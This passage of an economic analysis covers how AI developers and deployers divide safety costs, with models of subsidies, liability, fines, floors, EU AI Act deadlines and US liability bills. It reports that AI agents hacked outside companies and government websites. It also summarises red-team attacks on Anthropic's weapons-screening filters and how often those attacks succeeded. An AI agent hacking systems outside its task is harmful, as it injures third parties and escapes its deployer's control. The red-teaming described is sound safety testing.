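| 40 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

When more deployers share the market, each one sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents, so its safety target falls. The developer does more safety work because its data now benefits more customers. With 24 or more deployers, the developer's work alone takes every product past the deployers' target, and the deployers stop adding data. Beyond that point, final safety rises slightly with the number of deployers.

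Greater similarity between products also lowers the target at first, because it reduces deployers' sales and profits. With ten deployers, the target falls from 13 when products are unrelated to about 7.4 at a similarity of 0.9. Above 0.9, the target rises slightly because a deployer with lower accident costs can win more customers from its rivals.

Winning customers from rivals doesn't benefit the industry as a whole, so deployers spend more on safety than would maximize joint profits. With ten deployers and a similarity of 0.5, they choose a target of 8, while a target of 4 would maximize joint profits. Tsoy also calculates "market welfare", the sum of customers' benefits and the firms' profits, which is highest at a target of about 7.7. But with only two deployers, the target they choose is always below the one that maximizes market welfare.

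Market welfare leaves out any harm to customers or patients that the firms do not pay for, so an appendix adds it. If patients suffer as much uncompensated, avoidable harm per sale as accidents cost the deployer, the best target in the example rises to 10.6. The appendix also describes an opposing effect, in which safety work makes a product cheaper to supply, deployers sell more of it, and the accidents that no data can prevent become more common.

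A fee per token, unlike a subscription, raises the cost of each sale. This puts a deployer at a disadvantage against its rivals, and it loses more profit than the developer receives. In the ten-deployer example, the developer would choose only 4.1 units under a token fee, compared with 6.25 under a subscription.

These results apply to a market where every deployer releases its product at the same time. If firms choose their own timing, Choi and colleagues describe a race to the bottom that can lead them to release too early, even when their joint interests match society's. Such a race is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, as they might be if every deployer rented the same model. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to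 keep up with rivals. Deployers could plausibly release a tool too soon and then spend heavily on its safety once accidents start to drive customers away.

### Whom to subsidise

The deployers' safety target determines which subsidy makes products safer. While deployers are still adding data, subsidizing them lowers the price of data and raises the target, whereas subsidizing the developer only moves work from the deployers to the developer. Once deployers stop adding data, the developer's work determines final safety, so subsidizing the developer makes products safer.

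The table compares paying half of the data costs in the markets with 10 and 40 deployers.

| Who receives the subsidy | Final safety, 10 deployers | Public cost | Final safety, 40 deployers | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 8.0 | 0 | 5.9 | 0 |
| deployers | 11.3 | 50 | 6.4 | 28 |
| developer | 8.0 | 12 | 7.4 | 27 |
| both | 11.3 | 47 | 7.4 | 27 |

With 40 deployers, a subsidy for deployers has no effect unless it covers more than about 41 per cent of their costs, because below that rate their target is still lower than what the developer already provides. At 50 per cent, they start adding data again, but the developer cuts its level from 35 units to 25 because cheaper data makes the developer's work less valuable to the deployers.

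The same effect explains why, with ten deployers, subsidising both sides costs less than subsidising deployers alone. If only deployers receive a subsidy, the developer cuts its level from 6.25 to 1.6. When both sides receive the same percentage, the developer stays at 6.25 and the deployers need less public money to reach the same target. In this example, an authority that offers both sides the same rate does not need to know whether deployers are still investing.

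A tax credit is one way to offer such a subsidy. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose a US tax credit for AI safety research and incentives for people who buy secure AI products. They would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. Tsoy's model implies that a credit only developers could claim might mostly pay for work that deployers would otherwise have done.

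Such a credit could still be worthwhile. With ten deployers, paying half of the developer's costs leads it to choose 25 units, the same amount the industry would choose. The firms gain 18.25 and the public pays 12. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the firms could finance part of such a subsidy. In this example, they could finance all of it and still leave the firms 6.25 better off, though patients would be no safer.

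### Fines, audits and floors

An authority can also raise safety without subsidies. It can fine deployers for accidents, set a minimum safety level for the finished product, or audit the developer and require a minimum level of data. The next table compares these policies with the subsidies in the ten-deployer market.

| Policy | Developer's level | Each deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployers' combined profit | Public money |
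|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.25 | 5.5 | 8.0 | – | – | 0 |
| fines that double the cost of avoidable accidents | 6.25 | 8.8 | 11.3 | −33.1 | −33.1 | brings in revenue |
| floor of 11.3 on the product | 6.25 | 8.8 | 11.3 | −4.9 | −4.9 | 0 |
| audit that requires 25 units from the developer | 25 | 3.0 | 8.0 | −6.3 | +12.5 | 0 |
| half of deployers' data costs | 1.6 | 10.1 | 11.3 | +18.7 | +14.1 | 50 |
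| half of developer's data costs | 25 | 3.0 | 8.0 | +5.8 | +12.5 | 12 |

The profit columns show changes from the first row. They leave out the effect of changes in rivals' costs, and the last column leaves out the cost of running the policy.

The fines and the floor produce the same level of safety, but the fines cost the firms almost seven times as much because deployers also pay for the accidents that still happen. To set a floor, the authority has to know what level to aim for, whereas a fine lets each deployer decide how much prevention is worthwhile. If either policy is so strict that it takes away the whole gain from using AI, deployers may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market.

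The audit of the developer does not raise final safety while deployers are still adding data, but it raises the industry's total profit by 6.25 because it forces the developer to make the investment that the deployers could not agree to pay for. With 40 deployers, the same kind of audit would also raise final safety if it required more than the 35 units the developer already uses.

Tsoy assumes that enforcement is perfect. A deployer that ignored the floor of 11.3 and stayed at 8 would save 3.3 on data and lose 2.3 through extra accidents, a net gain of about 1. If inspectors caught it one time in ten, the fine would have to be about 10 to deter it, more than the 8.8 it would spend on data if it complied.

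In another appendix, Tsoy finds that moving part of the deployers' existing liability for accidents to the developer changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the developer charges higher fees. In that version of the model, however, the two firms agree on the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. If the contract left that work to the deployer, a deployer that paid only half of the accident costs would lower its target from 8 to about 5.7. A similar split of liability led the deployer in an earlier example to skip its clinical test.

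Adding liability, instead of moving it, has two opposing effects. It makes prevention more valuable, but it also makes AI products less profitable, so firms sell fewer of them and have less reason to invest. Tsoy finds that safety investment rises if safety work can prevent most accidents, but may fall otherwise.

### Why floors do not backfire here

In the safety-floor game described earlier, some floors on the deployer's product made the product less safe. Tsoy proves that a product floor never lowers the developer's investment, as long as the firms stay in the market. The two models differ in how deployers respond to the developer's work and in when the firms agree on payment.

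In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a deployer adds the same amount of safety however safe the product is when it receives it. Each extra unit of safety brings in the same revenue, but its cost rises with the amount the deployer has already added, so the deployer stops when the next unit would cost more than it brings in. In Tsoy's model, each unit of data costs the same, but its benefit shrinks as the product becomes safer, so the deployer stops at a particular level of final safety.

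Suppose the developer cuts its work for the hospital tool from the equivalent of 2.5 units to 1. If the deployer always adds 5.5 units, the product's total falls from 8 to 6.5. A floor of 7.5 would then protect the developer from the consequences of doing less, because the deployer would have to add 1 more unit, making up most of the 1.5-unit cut. If the deployer instead adds 7 units to keep the total at 8, the floor makes no difference.

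If the developer does one unit less safety work, a deployer replaces roughly u/(u + v) of it, where u is how quickly the benefit of extra safety falls as the product gets safer, and v is how quickly the cost of extra work rises as the deployer does more. This fraction is 0 in Laufer and colleagues' model, where u is 0, and 1 in Tsoy's, where v is 0. Real deployers may fall somewhere in between.

Filling the gap is not enough to prevent backfiring once deployers have stopped adding data. In the market with 40 deployers, the developer alone brings every product to 5.9. Suppose the firms had agreed, before the developer invested, that it would receive half of what the deployers save through fewer accidents. It would still choose 5.9 without a floor, but with a floor of 5 it could stop work, leave the deployers to bring their products up to 5, and collect nearly as much. Under this agreement,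 any floor between about 4 and 5.9 would backfire.

When the fee is bargained after the investment, the developer is no longer tempted to stop work, because each deployer would then face a larger data bill and agree to a lower fee. In Tsoy's version of the 40-deployer market, a floor of 5 therefore changes nothing. A floor of 8 leads the developer to raise its level from 35 units to 64, because it now saves deployers work that the law would otherwise require.

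The timing of payment would also change the earlier game. Suppose its two firms bargained over a fixed fee after the developer had invested and split the gain equally. With the same costs and revenue, the developer would do 0.25 units and the product's safety would reach 0.75. A floor below 0.75 would not reduce that safety, and a floor above it would make the developer do more. In these examples, late bargaining is enough to prevent a floor from backfiring, while filling the gap prevents this only as long as deployers are still adding data.

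Researchers could study how deployers respond to a developer's safety work by comparing versions of its model. If a new version is safer and deployers fill gaps, they should cut their own testing and data work while their products' accident rates stay about the same. If they add a fixed amount, their own work should stay the same and accident rates should fall. The best evidence would come from a version that changed in safety but not in capability, because a more capable model might also attract new and riskier uses. Deployers would also have to know about the change in safety to adjust their own work in response.

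Researchers could use contracts to learn the timing of payment. They would need to know whether deployers negotiate after testing a finished model, and whether deployers pay more for one that saves them safety work. A large hospital supplier may be able to negotiate this way, but a two-person firm that pays a published price probably cannot. A developer might still raise or lower that price after learning how useful its model is.

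### When deployers differ

Tsoy's main results assume that all deployers have the same costs. An appendix lets costs differ, which gives each deployer its own target. If the developer's work stays below every target and the fees are subscriptions, the developer's choice does not change, so it would still be 6.25 units for ten deployers with very different costs. When the developer's work falls between the lowest and highest targets, Tsoy finds no easily interpreted formula, but a numerical example is straightforward.

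Suppose five deployers have a target of 12 and five have a target of 2. The developer chooses 5 units, which are worth 2.2 to each deployer. The deployers with the low target add nothing, while the others add 9.8 each.

| Who receives half of its data costs | Safety of the low-target products | Safety of the high-target products | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2.2 | 12.0 | 0 |
| deployers | 2.8 | 17.0 | 43 |
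| developer | 3.4 | 12.0 | 5 |
| both | 2.8 | 17.0 | 40 |

The subsidy to the developer improves the least safe products most and costs about an eighth as much as the subsidy to deployers. When the authority subsidises only deployers, 39 of the 43 it spends goes to those that already had the higher target, much as a uniform cost share mostly paid the deployer that needed it least. An authority worried about the weakest products should therefore subsidise the developer. But it may have good reason to prefer the subsidy to deployers if the high-target deployers sell medical tools and the others sell shopping assistants.

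The model also has a single developer. Tsoy argues that adding rival developers or open models would lower fees without changing how much the firms invest, because a deployer with a better alternative can bargain for a lower fee but has the same target. This argument assumes that switching is costly. If deployers could switch freely, competition would push fees down until developers earned nothing from serving customers and left the market. A deployer that switches to an open model loses the benefit of the developer's extra safety data. It would still bring its product to 8 in the ten-deployer market, at greater expense, but would reach only 4.5 instead of 5.9 in the 40-deployer market.

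The model covers frequent, limited errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. A deployer can estimate how much it loses from wrong summaries and decide how much data is worth buying, but it cannot do this for a disaster whose damages far exceed what it could pay, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

### When others bear the harm

Smaller accidents can also fall mostly on other people. In the hospital example, a patient may never learn that a missing allergy caused an injury, or may be unable to prove it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model how much deployers spend on checking the work of AI agents when they bear only a fraction ϑ of the harm. Each deployer increases its checking until

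marginal cost of checking = ϑ × marginal reduction in harm to society.

If a deployer bears only part of the harm (ϑ below 1), it checks too little, and as ϑ approaches 0 it stops checking. If the marginal cost of checking rises in proportion to the amount done and each check prevents the same amount of harm, a deployer that bears a quarter of the harm does a quarter of the checking it should. Catalini and colleagues also treat checking as a public good, because one deployer's work produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use.

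The same idea fits into Tsoy's model if deployers pay only a fraction of the cost of avoidable accidents. The next table again uses the market with ten deployers.

| Share of accident costs that deployers bear | Deployers' target | Final safety | Who adds safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 8.0 | developer and deployers |
| 25% | 4.0 | 4.0 | developer and deployers |
| 4% | 1.6 | 1.9 | developer only |
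| 0% | none | 1.0 | nobody |

The developer has no stake of its own in accidents, so it invests in safety only to save deployers money. If accidents cost the deployers nothing, safety work cannot raise the developer's fee, so the developer does none and the product is only as safe as the model was to begin with.

Deployers stop adding data when they bear less than about 10 per cent of accident costs. Below that share, the case for subsidising the developer becomes stronger, even with only ten deployers. At 4 per cent, paying half of either side's data costs would raise final safety to about 2.3, but the subsidy would cost 2.2 if it went to the developer and 5.1 if it went to the deployers. That safety level is still far below the 8 that deployers would choose if they paid for every accident.

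Catalini and colleagues therefore favour policies that make deployers pay for more of the harm, such as strict liability, compulsory insurance and mandatory audit trails. In their model, a deployer's budget for checking rises with its liability and the number of agents it uses, and falls when the agents are better aligned with human intentions. Similarly, deployers in Tsoy's model do less when the developer does more. Catalini and colleagues expect deployers to hire experts to check AI work in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failures are expensive, and to go without them where the harm is diffuse or enforcement is weak.

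Weak liability may also drive careful firms out of the market, because buyers won't pay extra for checking they can't see and firms that skip it can charge less. Catalini and colleagues expect that under strong liability, sellers of AI agents would instead compete by offering to guarantee results and compensate customers for failures. That would favour firms with enough capital to cover large losses and good enough data to keep them rare. They have so far only sketched these extensions of their main model and plan to formalise them fully.

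## Who bears the costs in practice, 2025 to 2026

So far, almost every figure for the cost of safety work has been an assumption. The AI developer Anthropic has published cost measurements for one kind of safety work, filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Its filters, called constitutional classifiers, are smaller AI models that screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

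### The falling cost of a filter

The first version of the filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the main model and made it refuse another 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared that generation of filter with three newer designs. They paid people to attack the first three of these four designs and counted the attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

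| Filter | Running cost (earlier filter = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| earlier filter, reads questions and answers separately | 100 | 18.7 |
| reads each answer together with its question | about 150 | 8.9 |
| cheap filter first, expensive one only if needed | about 28 | 8.8 |
| same, but reusing the main model's own calculations | under 4 | lowest of the four |

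The third design saves money because the cheap filter passes only about a tenth of the traffic to the expensive one. The last design also uses signals that the main model already produces while writing its answer, so reading them costs almost nothing. If the earlier filter added 23.7 per cent to running costs, one that costs less than 4 per cent as much would add less than 1 per cent. This estimate is rough because the main models also changed between versions.

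The 2025 figure is close to the earlier example of a filter that cost 1 per million tokens when the tokens cost 4. The surcharge of 1 there took almost 10 per cent of each user's earnings. With the new filter, the surcharge would be about 0.04 and take 0.4 per cent, so it would hardly matter whether the developer charged by the token or absorbed the cost.

Most of the remaining expense is people's time. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newest system. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $170,000, or $17 each if split among 10,000 deployers. A deployer that wanted the same assurance from its own tests would have to pay the full sum, which is a strong argument for having the developer pay for this kind of work.

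Refusals also take up staff time for deployers and their customers, which does not appear in the developer's computing bill. If the hospital tool refused 0.38 per cent of 10,000 summaries, clinicians would have to write 38 by hand, which would take more than six hours at ten minutes each. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newest filter flags 0.05 per cent of traffic, which would mean five summaries and less than an hour. Hospital notes may set off the filter more or less often than ordinary conversations do.

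These filters also fit poorly with the assumption in Tsoy's model that the developer works on safety only to save its deployers money. Blocking questions about nerve agents saves the maker of a hospital tool almost nothing, so a developer that pays for such a filter must have other reasons, such as its reputation, its convictions or fear of regulation. The cost-share model fits this case better because the developer in it gains something from each unit of safety. Tsoy's assumption may still be close to the truth for missed allergies.

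Deployers' safety costs are harder to measure. A nurse who compares a summary with the full notes may be testing the product, training a colleague or answering a customer's complaint, and an accountant could record the hour as any of the three. A survey of deployers' safety budgets would have the same relabelling problem as a cost share.

### What a contract can shift

The contract between the developer and the deployer helps determine who pays after an accident. It may cap what the developer owes the deployer, and it may include an indemnity, a promise by one firm to cover the other's losses. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter liability, contends that developers routinely use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

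The evaluation described earlier costs the developer 20 and saves it 50 by making a claim for 5,000 one percentage point less likely. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees and the deployer pays 1,000 a year, the evaluation saves the developer only 10, so the developer skips it. The developer would run the evaluation only if annual fees were above 2,000.

A cap tied to fees therefore gives the developer the least reason to protect its smallest customers. The effect is weaker for work that protects many customers. If the same evaluation protected three deployers with fees of 1,000 each, it would save the developer 30 and be worth running. The developer is most likely to skip tests designed for one small customer's product.

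The cap binds only the firms that signed the contract. A patient who suffers an allergic reaction did not sign it and may be able to sue the developer directly. The developer could then use an indemnity to recover the money from the deployer, if the deployer has it. A two-person deployer might go bankrupt first, leaving the developer with the loss. That risk could give the developer a stronger reason to evaluate the model than the contract suggests.

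In Tsoy's model, moving liability from one firm to the other changes nothing, because the two renegotiate the fee and agree on the deployer's safety work. A national hospital supplier may have enough bargaining power to do this, but a small deployer that clicks to accept published terms does not. The liability split in a developer's standard contract therefore matters most for these small deployers.

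The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would prohibit contracts in which developers unreasonably limit their liability, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. A developer that could no longer cap its liability would probably raise its prices, so deployers would pay part of the cost in advance. The developer would also have a reason to prevent accidents.

### What European law requires of each firm

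The European Union's AI Act gives the two firms different duties. The Act calls the hospital the "deployer" and the company that sells the note-summarising tool the "provider" of an AI system. Below, "deployer" still means the company that sells the tool.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In general, a developer must document its model and give firms that build on it enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, must also evaluate those models and reduce the dangers they find.

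Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in an interview that about three weeks after enforcement began, the Commission asked some developers about their safety practices (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). He cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received such requests.

In a Stackelberg game, the follower must be able to see what the leader has done, and the duty to inform deployers addresses this condition. Suppose a clinical test costs the deployer 30. It is worth 50 if the developer has not already run a similar test, and nothing if it has. A deployer that thinks the two cases equally likely expects a benefit of 25, so it skips the test even when the developer has not run one. With reliable documentation, the deployer would run the test if the developer had not run a similar one, and skip it otherwise.

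When a deployer builds a model into a product, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the deployer takes on those for the product, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. A deployer that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If training took 3 million hours of chip time, the deployer could use up to a million hours without taking on those duties. Fine-tuning on a few thousand patients' notes would use far less.

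This threshold measures computing rather than danger, and a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* identifies such fine-tuning as one way that rules for the original developer can fail. Many different firms modify models, so regulating all of them would be difficult and might stifle innovation. The paper therefore predicts that authorities will need to make the original developer guard against harmful modifications, for example by restricting what customers can change. It also allows for regulating modifiers directly where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

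Restrictions on fine-tuning would have a drawback, because deployers also use fine-tuning to make products safer. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.31 if the deployer's safety work costs four times as much. A developer that blocked all fine-tuning to protect its safeguards could leave the hospital tool worse at spotting allergies.

### A postponed deadline as a test

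The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties had been due to start in August 2026 for AI that is high-risk because of its use, and in August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
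| enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| duties on products that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools | 2 December 2027 |
| duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last date would apply to the hospital tool if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification. A program that only summarises notes might not count as one, in which case the high-risk duties might not apply to it.

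Until December 2027, the EU therefore comes close to regulating developers alone, although some bans and transparency rules already apply to deployers, medical devices have long had their own safety rules, and revised product liability rules that cover software take effect during the same period. The sequence still resembles an experiment for which the two main models of safety floors predict different results. The table combines results from the earlier examples, with a developer floor of 0.5 and a product floor of 1.0 in the fine-tuning game, and a developer floor of 25 and a product floor of 11.3 in Tsoy's market with ten deployers. The two models use different units.

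| Rules in force | Deployer's own work, fine-tuning game | Final safety, fine-tuning game | Each deployer's own work, Tsoy | Final safety, Tsoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| developer only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| developer and product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.3 | 11.3 |

Both models predict that deployers will do more safety work once the rules cover their products. Their predictions differ for the period when only developers have duties. Deployers work as much as before in the fine-tuning game but cut their work by almost half in Tsoy's market. To test which prediction holds, a researcher would need to know how many hours the deployers spend testing each release and how the same deployers' finished products perform in independent tests.

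The effect of developers' duties is hard to isolate because a developer usually sells the same model inside and outside the EU, which leaves no clean comparison group. Duties that start later allow a better comparison. For eight months from December 2027, makers of recruitment tools will have duties that makers of AI medical devices do not yet have. Suppose testing rises from 100 to 160 hours per release in the first group and from 100 to 120 in the second. The rules would then account for about 40 hours, if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Medical firms may prepare early, which would make the comparison less reliable.

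The developer-only period may also be uninformative. The strictest duties on developers concern large-scale dangers, and a developer could meet them without making medical summaries any more accurate. If deployers' testing then stayed the same, the result would fit either model. The period would be more informative where the developer's duties overlap with work deployers already do, such as preventing hackers from misusing a coding tool.

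An exemption for older products complicates the later comparison. A product already on the market before its deadline is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly, and selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same model. Deployers therefore have a reason to release products early and avoid significant design changes. Suppose a deployer finds a safer design in 2028 that would save it 40 in accident costs but trigger new duties that cost 100. It would keep the old design. The rules can therefore backfire in a way that the safety-floor models don't cover, because those models have no exemption for older products. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

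The postponed rules also require suppliers to cooperate with the firms that make high-risk products and give them the information they need. The Omnibus makes breaches of these duties subject to fines. Deployers will therefore get stronger rights to information only when their own duties begin. Until then, they rely on the general duty to document models and on whatever their contracts provide.

Maximum fines depend on the follower's size. For many offences, the Act sets the maximum at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small ones. The Omnibus extends the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. For such a firm with a turnover of 100 million euros, the maximum falls from 15 million to 3 million. A smaller fine makes the firm less likely to leave the market, but also gives it less reason to comply.

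The models leave out the cost of the delay because their leaders always keep their commitments. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. Deployers that had prepared on time had paid for work that was not yet required, while those that had waited saved money. If deployers now expect another postponement, more of them will wait, and the 2027 deadline will have less effect than a floor in a Stackelberg game would.

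### The American dispute over rogue agents

In the United States, the argument is mainly about who should pay after an accident. It became more urgent in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked outside companies and government websites (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). One reason to make developers pay, according to the Future of Life Institute, is that they alone control the model's design, training data and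 built-in safeguards.

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that companies should be held responsible for the AI agents they deploy, because an agent acts for its deployer just as an employee does. If a company had to answer for its employees' mistakes but could blame faulty AI for the same mistakes, it would have a reason to replace careful employees with error-prone software. Schneier accepts that liability may make some current uses of agents unprofitable.

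Two rulings that Schneier cites support part of this view. Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot promised, although it argued the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. But neither ruling divided a loss between a developer and a separate deployer, because Google was both and the Air Canada passenger had a claim only against the airline. A deployer that loses such a case could still try to recover the money from the developer.

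Existing American law may leave some victims with nobody to sue. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

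Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil law. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could be used against AI companies, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

Several proposals would settle the matter in different ways.

| Proposal | When the developer pays | When the deployer or user pays |
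|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty | unauthorised modification or misuse |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill, 2026 | reckless design | reckless deployment |
| Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, 2026 | harm, even after reasonable care | the draft focuses on developers |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill, 2026 | catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect | exempt |

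Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, and that their bill covers both developers and those who operate the agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That matters for people like the injured patient, who has no contract with either firm.

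Shavell's framework helps to compare these proposals. As in the earlier example, if only the developer had to pay, it would do its evaluation, but the deployer would not do its test unless the developer's contract required the test and the developer could check it. Hawley and Murphy's bill gives both firms a duty, but recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a firm that skipped a worthwhile test out of ordinary carelessness might owe nothing. If that were true of both firms, neither would do the work and the victim would bear the loss.

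The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and able to pay. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the deployer would stay in the case, which would protect victims. But a deployer that rented its model from a rich developer would have little to fear from a claim, so it would have less reason to run its own tests than a deployer whose developer was small or untraceable. A deployer might also avoid fine-tuning a model for safety if it feared that a court would treat this as an unauthorised modification.

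Under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill (2026), a victim could recover the full loss from any leading AI developer in the chain, and those developers would then divide it according to how much each had contributed. The bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not apply to a single missed allergy. Developers that release a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. They cannot switch off the copies or filter their use, so their main options would be to do more safety work before release or not to release the model.

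Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds two parties that most of the models leave out: the cloud company that runs the AI model and the user who gives the agent its task. If a loss were divided equally among four parties, each would get only a quarter of the benefit from its own precautions. In the earlier example, a quarter of 50 is 12.5, too little to justify either the test at 30 or the evaluation at 20.

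The White House has relied on promises and warnings. On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October, a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It did not specify a penalty for refusing, so firms can hardly factor one into their safety spending. Emergent, a company that sells app-building tools, reports in its news page *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such relief could encourage reporting, but it would also reduce what incidents cost those companies unless victims could still sue.

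Europe has a similar gap, because the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the consequences with Jahangir and favours a new attempt. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has argued that the AI Act is enough for the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act's fines go to public budgets, so they do not compensate injured patients.

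### What public money pays for

The best-documented subsidies, the Beijing and Shenzhen programmes that Qian and colleagues describe, are for computing, not safety. If every recipient got the maximum rate, the budgets would support about 333 million yuan of computing a year in Beijing and 1 billion in Shenzhen. A deployer could use some of that computing to rerun its safety tests or check summaries automatically. But the subsidy would not cover the time of clinicians who read patients' notes, which may be the deployer's main safety cost.

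These programmes therefore provide little evidence about Tsoy's predictions for subsidies to deployers' safety work. A city could test those predictions by reserving part of its budget for safety evaluations and comparing recipients with similar firms that just missed out. It would have to check that recipients were not relabelling already planned computing as safety evaluation.

In the EU, each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI systems, in operation by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk products after sale by 2 September 2027. Both measures could lower the cost of a deployer's safety work without anyone having to decide which of its expenses count as safety spending. A template saves firms of any size roughly the same amount of drafting, so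 relative to budget it should help a two-person company more than a national hospital supplier.
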